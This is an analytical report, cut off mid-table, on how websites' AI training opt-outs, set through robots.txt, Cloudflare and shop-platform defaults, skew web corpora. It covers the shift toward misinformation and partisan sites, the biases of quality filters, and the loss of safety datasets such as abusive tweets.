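Some publishers now list the crawlers they admit instead of those they refuse. They block every new crawler until they approve it, so they no longer have to keep track of new crawler names. Reuters and Time started blocking all AI bots by default in May 2026, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The Atlantic had done so in late 2025, and the magazine publisher People Inc. in early 2026. The change increased the number of crawler names People Inc. blocks from about 2,100 to over 30,000.

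Sources differ on whether the Wall Street Journal blocks AI crawlers. Press Gazette names it among the 34% of 50 leading news publishers that blocked all 11 AI crawlers in one analysis, but FT Strategies found in July 2026 that the Journal's robots.txt file allowed OpenAI's crawlers. Either the Journal changed its file between the two counts or the counts covered different crawlers.

| Count | Sites | What counted as a refusal | Share refusing |
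|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda, October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any signal aimed at AI or text mining | 0.70% to 3.82%, by country |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Random sample of corpus domains | Full block of any listed crawler | 3.4% |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | 2,000 largest corpus domains | Full block of any listed crawler | 26.5% |
| Zyte, September 2026 | 11,100 popular sites | Rule against a named AI crawler | 12.7% |
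| Zyte, September 2026 | 11,100 popular sites | The same, or a blanket ban | 39.9% |
| Reuters Institute, end of 2023 | Top news sites in ten countries | Block of OpenAI's crawlers or of all crawlers | 48% |
| FT Strategies, July 2026 | 70 large publishers | Full block of GPTBot | 56% |

All of these counts rely on publicly readable files, so they miss sites that block crawlers at the network level without saying so in robots.txt. Cloudflare can see such blocks among its own customers. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training and under 1% blocked search. More than a fifth of all web domains use Cloudflare, so if the 17% applies to domains, its customers alone would account for blocks on over 3% of all domains.

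### Who writes the refusal

For most websites, a shop platform, hosting company or content delivery network writes the robots.txt file. Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains were using its managed file to refuse training. Cloudflare said it launched the service because many sites had no time to create or manage their own file. Lawenda calls an opt-out that an intermediary sets for its users "delegated consent".

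To find out who had set each signal, he compared the robots.txt files with the templates of known vendors. He classed an opt-out as a vendor default if the vendor writes it unless the owner objects, and as a vendor option if the owner has to switch it on. He also looked for identical files on several sites, which suggest that the owners used the same plugin or copied the same list. He classed the remaining opt-outs as individual files.

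Vendor defaults produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Almost all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, close to Germany's. In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 90% of the difference between the Czech Republic and Germany and 84% of the difference between Slovakia and Germany. These are associations, and he identified the platforms from the same files that contain the opt-outs. Still, national attitudes to AI would not easily explain the pattern.

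Site owners mostly keep the default setting. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95% of its shops had the block. Shoptet's default was present on 60% to 67% of its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops. Squarespace, a website builder, leaves its opt-out off until the owner selects it, and only 0.19% of its live sites had it on. Owners' views on AI training are unlikely to explain all of the 500-fold difference between IdoSell and Squarespace.

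Individual files made up 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, but not all of them record an owner's decision either. When Lawenda had a sample labelled, 43% of the individual files in it appeared to come from software.

A default can also change a country's opt-out rate almost overnight. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the refusal appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software release. If nothing else changed, the Czech rate more than quadrupled in a few weeks, and hardly any owner needed to have changed their mind. (Lawenda suggests that researchers use such changes as natural experiments.)

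Much of this opted-out text is probably still available to developers. Shoptet opts out with a Content Signal, the form used for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones, and most crawlers do not yet read Content Signals. A researcher who respects the signal when building a corpus would therefore exclude text from many Czech shops that commercial developers may still be collecting.

### The refusals that Common Crawl cannot record

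Coverage error makes Lawenda's lists understate the opt-out rate. The lists come from Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so they leave out many of the sites that block it.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes a list of all 493,505 registered .sk domains, so Lawenda could measure the error. He drew 10,000 domains at random and got a response from 7,787.

| Slovak sites in the random sample | Number | Opt out | Block CCBot |
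|---|---|---|---|
| On Common Crawl's list | 2,010 | 2.94% | 0.35% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 4.78% | 2.75% |
| All | 7,787 | 4.30% | about 2.1% |

The list gives an opt-out rate of 2.94%, while the random sample gives 4.30% (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The list's rate is 1.36 percentage points lower, or about a third, and the claim that it misses a third of Slovak opt-outs refers to this gap. The list misses far more than a third of the individual opted-out sites. It includes only about 59 of the 335 in the sample, because it leaves out three quarters of Slovak sites of every kind.

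Opt-outs that do not name CCBot were slightly more common on the list (2.59%) than off it (2.03%), but the difference could be due to chance. Blocks on CCBot therefore account for the whole gap. Lawenda calls this result "close to definitional", because a crawler cannot record a site that blocks it. However, the size of the gap was not known in advance, and it is large enough to matter.

The Common Crawl list is also misleading about who sets Slovak opt-outs. Vendor defaults produced 71% of the opt-outs on the list but only 30% of those in the random sample. Shoptet's Content Signal does not stop CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's managed file does block CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list.

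The other four registries do not publish their domains, so the size of the error there is unknown, though Polish data offer a hint. Among Polish domains from the same three crawls as the other countries' lists, 1.32% opted out, compared with 7.78% of those Lawenda found by following links. The difference is in the same direction as in Slovakia, although sites found through links may differ in other ways.

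Longpre and colleagues' audit is less prone to this error. Its domains come from corpora whose crawls ended between 2019 and June 2023, before GPTBot existed, so a site that first blocked CCBot in response to the AI boom could still be in the sample. A researcher who starts from a 2026 crawl, deletes the sites that refuse training, and compares the result with the full crawl will underestimate the loss, because many sites that block CCBot were never in that crawl.

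### What a default does to the remaining text

When a platform opts its customers out by default, the missing text comes from the kinds of customers it serves, even if their opinions of AI play no part. Suppose a country has 2,000 online shops, half of them on a platform with a default opt-out and half on one without. If 600 shops keep the default and no others opt out, 1,400 shops remain in the data, and the opt-out platform's share falls from 50% to 29%.

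The amount of bias depends on who uses each platform and what language they write in. If the shops on both platforms write similar product descriptions, the corpus contains less shop text but is otherwise much the same. If the opt-out platform serves small local sellers and its competitor serves international chains, the remaining text will read more like the chains' descriptions. Shoptet's customers write mostly in Czech, Slovak and Hungarian, which have far less text online than English, and Lawenda notes that a few platforms' defaults change how much text in these languages is available for training.

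An analyst can often identify a shop's platform from the layout of its robots.txt file, which makes text lost to a platform's block easier to correct for than text lost to an owner's own refusal. The text is missing at random (MAR) if, within each platform and language, the shops that stay resemble those that leave. The correction could fail on IdoSell, where the remaining shops are the 5% without the block, because merchants who sought out the setting may not be typical. An owner's own refusal can depend on what the site publishes, as when a newspaper blocks GPTBot to protect its investigations. Reputable news sites refuse far more often than misinformation sites do.

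On other platforms, the lack of an opt-out is no better evidence of what owners want. Squarespace sites usually allow AI crawlers because their owners never changed the default setting. If Squarespace reversed that default, most of those sites would probably block the crawlers.

Some defaults depend on whether a page shows advertisements. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for all domains new to its network. Cloudflare softened the rule in August. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad-funded domains now default to a setting that disallows training but admits cooperating search crawlers. Cloudflare also decides which crawlers are on the refused list and adds new ones as they appear. Ad-funded text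 is therefore more likely to be missing from training data than text on a charity's or a government's site, even if the owners have the same views.

### Why each developer loses different text

The missing text also differs between developers, because many sites refuse some companies and not others. In C4's largest domains, Longpre and colleagues found that sites refusing OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens in April 2024. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI training and 4.1% for Meta. Some of this difference reflects fame more than preference, since owners seem to refuse the companies they have heard of, which benefits lesser-known developers.

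Mistakes have the same effect. On 4.5% of the websites, the owner had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", two names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not ClaudeBot. Those owners presumably meant to refuse Anthropic.

The differences look smaller in newer data, though the samples are not comparable. In September 2026, Zyte found rules against GPTBot on 8.4% of popular sites, against ClaudeBot on 6.3% and against Google-Extended on 5.6%. Among the sites that IPTC tracks, 41.3% block CCBot, the highest share for any crawler, followed closely by ByteDance's Bytespider and then GPTBot.

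When a site blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, it affects every developer that uses Common Crawl. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 83.4% of the large sites that blocked any of the listed organisations also blocked Common Crawl. The share was lower among the ordinary sites in Lawenda's data that block AI crawlers by name, ranging from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

Google has a different advantage, since few site owners are willing to disappear from its search results. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample left at least some access open to Google's search crawler, while 33 fully blocked Google-Extended. Cloudflare estimated in late 2025 that Google fetches 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. Google may not train on all of these pages, but because it collects them, many sites' text is absent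 from its training data only if Google removes it afterward.

AI companies can still get opted-out text by paying for a licence, and some publishers may block bots partly to start that negotiation. Reuters blocks AI bots by default but has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta. Its head of agency, Alphonse Hardel, told Digiday that the block is partly an invitation to negotiate: "if you want this, let's have a conversation".

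Robots.txt is a poor guide to licensing deals. FT Strategies found that the Associated Press blocks GPTBot although it has a content agreement with OpenAI. A developer can receive a partner's articles through a private feed or archive instead of a crawler. Time also has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but it allows the company's crawlers despite its default block. A licence doesn't prove that the text was used for training, since some contracts cover only quoting or summarising articles in a chatbot's answers. When a licence does include training, the developer regains text from publishers with enough bargaining power to sell it, but the text of a local newspaper that blocks the same crawler and never gets an offer stays out of the training data.

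## Whose writing and which viewpoints drop out of web corpora?

Reputable journalism drops out of web corpora far more often than misinformation, and politically balanced websites drop out more often than partisan ones. Newspapers refuse AI crawlers more often than online-only outlets do, and young software companies rarely refuse them. There is less evidence about language, and even less about minority communities. Nearly all the evidence comes from robots.txt files, so it shows what a corpus would lose if its developer obeyed them, though commercial developers may have lost less.

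### Reputable news and misinformation

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of misinformation and reputable sites. It takes its sites from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates news sources for accuracy and political bias. The 710 misinformation sites were those that MBFC labelled as questionable sources or as sources of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, rated low or very low for factual reporting, and gave low credibility overall. The 3,369 reputable sites had high credibility, high or very high ratings for factual reporting, and an MBFC classification of pro-science, least biased, or slightly left or right of centre.

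The researchers requested the robots.txt file of all 4,079 sites from seven locations around the world and searched the files for rules against 63 AI crawlers. When a site's responses differed by location, they used the most permissive one. They obtained valid files from 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites' files named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites' files named fewer than one.

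Archived copies show that the gap has grown. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked an AI crawler, rising to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Reputable publishers also seem to follow news about AI more closely. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites went from partly allowing the crawler to blocking it, and almost all of them were reputable.

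Popular sites of every kind opt out more, so popularity could explain some of the difference. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked this by comparing the popularity of the blocking sites in the two groups. The groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites on the web but diverged below that, and the researchers concluded that popularity alone does not determine whether news sites block AI crawlers. However, only 15 misinformation sites were in the top 10,000, and one of those was unreachable. Four of the other 14 (29%) blocked an AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, so popularity probably accounts for part of the gap.

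The counts can be used to calculate how opt-outs would change a corpus drawn from these sites. Of the 3,672 sites with a valid file, 493 (13.4%) are misinformation sites. If a developer drops every site that blocks any AI crawler, 1,271 reputable sites and 448 misinformation sites remain, and the misinformation share rises to 26.1%. The share nearly doubles because 91% of the misinformation sites stay, compared with 47% of all sites.

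This calculation treats a block on one crawler as a block on all of them. Some developers apply this rule. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model whose developers removed every site that blocked any of about 13 listed crawlers. A company that obeys only the rules for its own crawler would lose fewer sites. The table applies each crawler's blocking rate, taken from archived files of May 2025, to the same 3,672 sites.

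| Sites removed | Reputable sites lost | Misinformation sites lost | Misinformation share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 13.4% |
| Those blocking any AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| Those blocking GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.7% | 23.7% |
| Those blocking CCBot | 48.2% | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| Those blocking Google-Extended | 43.5% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| Those blocking ClaudeBot | 42.0% | 2.9% | 20.6% |

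For GPTBot alone, the share rises from 13.4% to 23.7%. The choice of crawler makes fairly little difference because the same publishers tend to block several. IPTC found that 194 of the 504 publishers it sampled block GPTBot, and 86% of those 194 also block ClaudeBot.

A more serious limitation is that the table counts sites, whereas models train on text. If each reputable site published ten times as much text as each misinformation site, removing the blocking sites would raise misinformation from 1.5% to 3.4% of the text. The starting share also depends on which sites MBFC rated, so 13.4% is not an estimate of how much of the web's news is misinformation. The relative change is more informative. Removing every site that blocks an AI crawler multiplies the ratio of misinformation to reputable news by about 2.3, if blocking sites publish about as much as the others in their group. Large publishers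 block more often than small ones, so the true factor may be higher.

About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid robots.txt file, and crawlers usually treat a missing file as permission. If these sites count as open, along with the few reputable sites that lacked a file, the share of misinformation sites rises from 16.9% before opt-outs to 31.1% after.

Misinformation sites are also less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage while posing as ClaudeBot, 25.6% of misinformation sites and 24.8% of reputable sites blocked the request. They repeated the test posing as another Anthropic crawler, and 56 misinformation sites blocked both. Only one of those 56 also disallowed both crawlers in its robots.txt file, compared with 47% of the reputable sites that blocked both. The sites' hosts may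 have set some of these blocks. If server blocks and robots.txt refusals overlap to a similar degree for ClaudeBot alone, removing every site that refuses it in either way leaves a misinformation share of about 20%. That is close to the figure in the table because server blocks remove additional reputable sites too.

Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, found a similar pattern using a separate set of ratings, the trust scores from the company NewsGuard. They checked the 500 news sites with the most engagement for rules against seven crawlers. Of the 414 high-quality sites, 67% had rules against at least one crawler, compared with 37% of the 63 medium-quality sites and 9% of the 23 low-quality sites. Only two low-quality sites had such rules, and one of them was MSNBC.com. With a sample of only 23, the rate among similar sites could plausibly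 be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

Removing the blocking sites from NewsGuard's list would raise the share of low-quality sites from 4.6% to about 11%, but high-quality sites would still make up 69%. Brewster and colleagues write that the blocks help explain why chatbots so often spread false claims. They did not examine any training data or compare models trained with and without the blocked sites, so their count does not support that conclusion. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its data to AI companies to improve their chatbots' answers.

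### Political leaning

The comparison of reputable and misinformation sites cannot show whether opt-outs favour one political side, because its reputable group excludes strongly partisan outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) provide better evidence in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 MBFC-rated news outlets and found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets.

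At those rates, removing the sites that block GPTBot would leave a corpus that drew equally on the three groups 19% neutral, 37% left-leaning and 44% right-leaning. The loss of neutral outlets is much larger than the difference between left and right.

Politics may not be the reason for the difference, however. In the same data, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. If more of the right-leaning outlets on MBFC's list have low ratings, the kind of outlet they are could explain their lower blocking rate better than their politics does. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same accuracy rating would help separate the two explanations, but the published rates are broken down by politics or by accuracy, not by both together.

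Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a measure of political leaning that does not depend on MBFC. Earlier researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and scored websites from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Among about 15,200 scored sites, 18.5% of those with scores between −0.5 and 0.5 barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those further left and 7.0% of those further right.

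Balanced sites appear to withdraw more than partisan ones on both measures, but the second shows almost no difference between left and right. It also implies a much weaker effect, since removing the sites that block GPTBot would increase the ratio of partisan to balanced sites by only about 14%. The two measures cover different sets of sites, since people on Twitter share many sites that are not news outlets. Whether opt-outs push a corpus to the right therefore depends on which sites it contains and how a researcher defines their politics.

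The gap in blocking rates between balanced and partisan sites is recent. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with partisan audiences blocked CCBot.

FineWeb, a large public collection of English text from Common Crawl, shows some sign of the same shift. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that strongly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of its text in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. Other passages of their paper give different shares, but all of them rise. If the rest of the text had come from balanced sites, opt-outs at the rates above would have raised the share from 27.7% to about 30%, enough to explain most of the increase. Changes in how Common Crawl selects pages or in how much each site publishes could also have contributed, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that opt-outs caused the increase.

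The researchers then compared which words appear together in partisan and balanced text. "Transgender" appeared unusually often with "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights" in text from left-leaning sites, and with "children", "women" and "school" in text from right-leaning sites. A corpus that loses balanced sites would therefore contain relatively more of these associations, though the researchers did not test whether a model trained on such a corpus would repeat them.

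Political leaning doesn't reliably predict whether the largest outlets block AI crawlers. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, lists seven leading British and American publishers that allowed all 11 AI crawlers in one analysis. They include Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report, but also The Independent and Politico. The Telegraph, the Daily Mail, the New York Post, HuffPost and The New York Times blocked every crawler.

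### Region and language

At the end of 2023, leading news outlets in the Global North were generally more likely to block AI crawlers than those in the Global South, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. But Polish outlets blocked OpenAI no more often than Mexican ones. In Germany, 60% of leading outlets blocked Google's AI crawler, compared with only 7% in Spain and Poland, or one of the 15 outlets studied in each country.

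Copyright law gives European publishers an additional reason to opt out. An EU directive allows text mining unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form. Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software, reports that publishers there settled on robots.txt to do this. It found 275 sites whose robots.txt files cite the directive, concentrated among European news sites.

Publishers in poorer countries also refuse training, and some may do so through a default setting. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 publishers, out of 502, that use Cloudflare's Content Signals. All 21 refuse training, and 14 are outside Europe and the United States, including two newspapers in Suriname, a news site in Chad, the Democratic Voice of Burma and the Taliban government's news site, Alemarah. All 14 have the same settings, which allow search, refuse training and express no preference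 about AI answers. The Taliban and a Burmese opposition broadcaster seem unlikely to have chosen the same policy independently, so a default from Cloudflare or another provider may explain the match. In a country with only a few news sites, such a default can remove a large part of the national press from a corpus that honors opt-outs.

The best evidence on language comes from the Swiss model. Removing opted-out sites cut its English corpus by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, and its corpus of other languages by about 4%, from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. Most of the non-English loss was in European languages with plenty of text online. On these figures, opt-outs slightly increase the share of smaller languages.

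This may not hold generally. The English corpus contained only pages that had passed a filter for educational value, so the two losses may differ because of the kind of page as well as the language. The developers also checked only for crawler blocks, so they missed refusals made through Content Signals, which most opted-out Czech and Slovak sites use. And a total for many languages is a poor guide to the loss in any single small one. Suppose a language has 20 websites, and one of them, a newspaper, holds half of all the text. If only the newspaper opts out, the opt-out rate is 5% but the language loses half its corpus.

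*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites an estimate that "digital language death", or exclusion from the digital sphere, affects about 95% of the world's languages. This coverage error began long before AI opt-outs. It makes each refusal a greater loss, because there may be no other site in the language to replace the missing one.

### Newspapers, small publishers and businesses

News publishers are more likely to block AI crawlers if they are large or began in print or broadcasting. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of 30 large publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with under 60% of the 500 largest publishers and under 10% of the top retailers. The Reuters Institute found that 57% of newspapers and magazines were blocking OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31%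 of outlets that began online.

Large publishers block AI crawlers more often than smaller ones, even though blocking seems to reduce their traffic more. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, the 30 large publishers lost about 7% of their traffic in the six weeks after they blocked AI crawlers, although the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Publishers ranked between 101st and 500th showed no loss, though traffic estimates for smaller sites are less reliable. Smaller publishers may lack the staff to maintain a list of crawlers, or may think that blocking is unlikely to lead to a licence. Neither study covers small local newspapers, so it is unclear how much local reporting opt-outs remove.

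Some of the largest publishers withhold their text from some AI developers but not others. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Le Monde, Bild, The Times and The Washington Post allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other companies, a difference they attribute to licensing agreements.

Commercial writing mostly stays in web corpora. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies in October 2026. Only 18, or 3.2%, blocked a crawler that collects training data, and 467 did not mention AI crawlers. These sites consist largely of marketing and documentation, and their owners want people to find them. Shopping sites also had a low blocking rate in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of popular websites, where 4.0% of them blocked GPTBot, compared with over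 14% of sites about news and politics.

This changes how the misinformation figures apply to a general web corpus. When a news-only corpus loses reputable news, much of that share goes to misinformation. In a corpus drawn from the whole web, most of it goes to shops, company pages and hobby sites. Misinformation still grows relative to reputable news, but its share of the whole corpus may hardly change.

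### Communities that withhold text on principle

A minority or Indigenous community may refuse AI training because it wants to decide who uses its language, stories or historical records. The robots.txt surveys above sort websites by country, popularity, topic, politics or accuracy, but do not identify which sites belong to such communities. The opt-out rates in these surveys therefore cannot show how much of the communities' writing is missing.

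Adding a label for community ownership would help, but robots.txt files don't record the reason for a refusal. An Indigenous archive that refuses crawlers after long discussion may publish the same line as a shop whose platform added it automatically. A community that objects strongly may also keep its material off the public web, so no survey of websites would count it.

When a community withdraws its own writing, what other people write about it usually stays. Suppose a corpus contains 100 documents about a small religious minority, 30 by members and 70 by outsiders. If all the members' sites opt out and the outsiders' do not, the corpus loses 30% of these documents but every account from inside the religion. For an analyst who knows only each document's topic, the members' documents are missing not at random (MNAR), and giving the remaining 70 more weight would not restore the members'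 views. Measuring how often this happens would require a list of each community's own sites and a way to tell members' writing from outsiders'.

### What quality filters remove

Developers' own filtering removes far more text than opt-outs do. Many developers use a quality filter, a program trained on examples of good and bad writing, to score each page and then discard the low-scoring ones. For 20 widely used languages, the Swiss developers kept only the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents. Opt-outs removed about 4% of the tokens in the same multilingual collection.

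Filters also favour some people's writing over others'. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, point out that many filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as examples of good text. They tested the filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, adds that these filters' quality ratings do not match other standards, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize.

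In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) used pages where website owners describe themselves to see whose sites various filters favoured. Filters for quality and English text favoured some occupations and regions over others, partly because they favoured certain topics. The results also depended on how developers built the filter and which texts they chose as good examples. *QuRating* (2024) reports similar effects for a newer method of selecting text. Selecting for writing style removed more pages by people who called themselves YouTubers or hackers, and mildly favoured European websites. Selecting for educational value removed more pages by bands, DJs and drummers.

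Opt-outs partly offset this preference, because they remove much of the professional news writing that filters favour. But they can add to the bias where a filter doesn't distinguish between accurate and inaccurate text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents: 300 reputable news articles, 100 misinformation articles written in the style of news, and 600 personal blog posts. A filter keeps 60% of anything that reads like news and 20% of the blog posts. Opt-outs then remove 60% of the remaining reputable news, 9% of the remaining misinformation and 3% of the remaining blog posts.

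| Share of the corpus | Original | After the filter | After the filter and opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| Personal blogs | 60% | 33% | 48% |

Reputable news ends with the same share it started with because the filter and the opt-outs offset each other. Blogs regain about half of the share they lost. Misinformation gains at both steps and more than doubles its share, because the filter treats it like news and the sites that publish it rarely opt out. The filter's rates are invented, and a developer could avoid the rise in misinformation by removing known misinformation sites by name, but that would not restore the reporting that reputable sites have withdrawn.

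A developer who relies on quality scores might not notice the loss. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked whether opt-outs had lowered the educational quality of FineWeb, using the scoring model that its creators use to select educational text. The share of text scoring at least 3 out of 5 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, even though many reputable news sites began refusing crawlers in the later period. The model scores how educational a page is, so a well-written page with false claims could score higher than an accurate news report.

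## Which kinds of harm become harder to study?

AI training opt-outs probably make most harms harder to study, because they remove text that reports, explains or counters a harm while leaving much of the text that contains it. Researchers have measured this only for misinformation. For hate, self-harm, sexual abuse, fraud and extremism, it is an inference from the kinds of websites that opt out. Datasets built from social media have the opposite problem, because abusive posts tend to disappear faster than ordinary ones.

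### Containing a harm and countering it

A web page that sells bleach as a cure for autism shares many words with pages that counter it, such as a newspaper's investigation of the seller, a doctor's advice page, or a mother's account of what the bleach did to her son. A safety classifier trained on few investigations and advice pages may flag the doctor's page along with the seller's, and a chatbot trained on few of them has less information to use when a parent asks about the supposed cure.

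*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) rates texts on a scale that captures this difference. A text scores 0 if it mentions a stereotype or an act of violence objectively, 1 if it implies a prejudice, 2 if it states a prejudice openly but without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence.

Many developers use cruder filters. The web corpus C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a list of obscene terms, including pages that discuss a slur to criticise it. Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal in one set of historical newspapers. They also cite evidence that blocking pornographic websites reduces LGBTQ+ text in a corpus. Filtering therefore removes some text that counters a harm before anyone opts out.

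Even human readers often need context to tell whether a tweet is abusive. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had people label 8,018 tweets twice, once in isolation and once with the preceding conversation. The labellers judged 1,472 tweets abusive in isolation but only 800 in context. One tweet that appeared to insult the victims in a sexual abuse case was mocking an official's limited sympathy for them. If the earlier tweet is missing, a labeller may count the mockery as abuse.

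### Six harms compared

The table gives the likely effect of website opt-outs on text that counters each harm.

| Harm | Countering text likely to leave | Countering text likely to stay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health misinformation | Health journalism, ad-funded medical sites | Advice from health agencies and charities | Measured for news in general, otherwise inferred |
| Hate and harassment | News reports, replies on closed platforms | Campaign groups' websites | Inferred |
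| Self-harm | Support forums that refuse for their members | Helplines and charities | Inferred |
| Sexual abuse | Investigations, survivors' interviews and forums | Charities' advice pages | Inferred |
| Fraud | Consumer journalism | Warnings from banks and other companies | Inferred, partly from companies' refusal rates |
| Extremism | News reports and analysis | Government and academic reports | Inferred, partly from refusal rates by political leaning |

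The evidence is strongest for health misinformation. Misinformation sites stay open to AI crawlers far more often than reputable news sites do, and the misinformation sites in that comparison included sources of pseudoscience, although no separate rate was reported for health sites. A public health agency wants people to find its advice and carries no advertisements, so Cloudflare's default for ad-funded pages would not affect it. A corpus might therefore keep the official guidance on a vaccine but lose news reports on who profits from rumours about it.

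Fraud may follow a similar pattern. The young software and finance companies that Mehri and colleagues checked rarely blocked training crawlers. If banks behave like them, most of the banks' scam warnings will remain in the training data while newspapers' consumer pages are removed. People who run fake shops have good reason to allow crawlers, since they want customers to find the shops, but how often they block crawlers is unknown.

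The closest available evidence on extremism is that strongly partisan sites opt out of AI training less often than politically balanced ones. Most partisan sites are not extremist, so this is weak evidence about propaganda or manifestos.

Hate and harassment differ from the other harms because much of the abuse is on social media. When a platform blocks crawlers, it withholds both the abuse and the replies that condemn it. Opt-outs could therefore make both scarcer without changing the ratio between them.

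Opt-outs are most likely to remove first-person accounts of self-harm and sexual abuse. A charity's page on how to help a suicidal friend stays online for anyone to collect, but a forum where people describe their own recovery may opt out of AI training to protect its members. The remaining text would then be mostly professional advice. Forums that encourage self-harm may also opt out, and none of the robots.txt surveys counts either kind of forum, so it is uncertain which kind of material is lost more.

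### What has happened to safety datasets

How well a safety dataset survives opt-outs depends mainly on whether its creators published the text or only pointers to it. RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give a model to see whether it continues them offensively. The sentences come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Scruples, a dataset for studying moral judgement, contains posts in which people describe a conflict and ask other Reddit users who was in the wrong. Both datasets include the text itself, so later opt-outs cannot shrink them.

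Refusals do make such datasets hard to update. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023 and closed its site to most crawlers in 2024. Google has reportedly licensed Reddit's data for training, as King and colleagues note in their study of privacy policies. A researcher without a licence would struggle to build an updated version of Scruples and have to test current models on moral disputes from before 2021.

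Datasets built from tweets are more fragile. Twitter, now X, let researchers share the ID numbers of tweets but not their text. To reuse a dataset shared this way, researchers had to download every tweet again, a process called rehydration, and could not recover any that had since disappeared. *The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, reviewed 26 datasets of abusive tweets in English or German and found that eight came only as ID numbers. Several well-known hate-speech datasets were released with the text, so the problem affects only part of the field.

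Deletion is the best-measured case of harmful text going missing selectively, though it is not an opt-out from AI training. Ordinary tweets disappear too, so the loss of abusive tweets needs to be compared with the rate for all tweets. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that 10.8% of all tweets were gone after ten days, more than half of those within the first 24 hours, and that about half of all tweets were gone after ten years.

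Assenmacher and colleagues tried to rehydrate 12 of the abusive-language datasets in early 2022 and again in March 2023. Ten of the 12 had both harmful and harmless tweets. In eight of those, a smaller share of the harmful tweets than of the harmless ones was still available, and in the other two the shares were equal. They report a median availability of 69% for all tweets and 54% for harmful ones, although the rates they list for individual datasets imply a median nearer 60% for harmful tweets. They also checked datasets of social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people.

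| Dataset | Harmful tweets or bots still available | Other tweets or accounts still available |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Waseem, 2016) | 54% | 91% |
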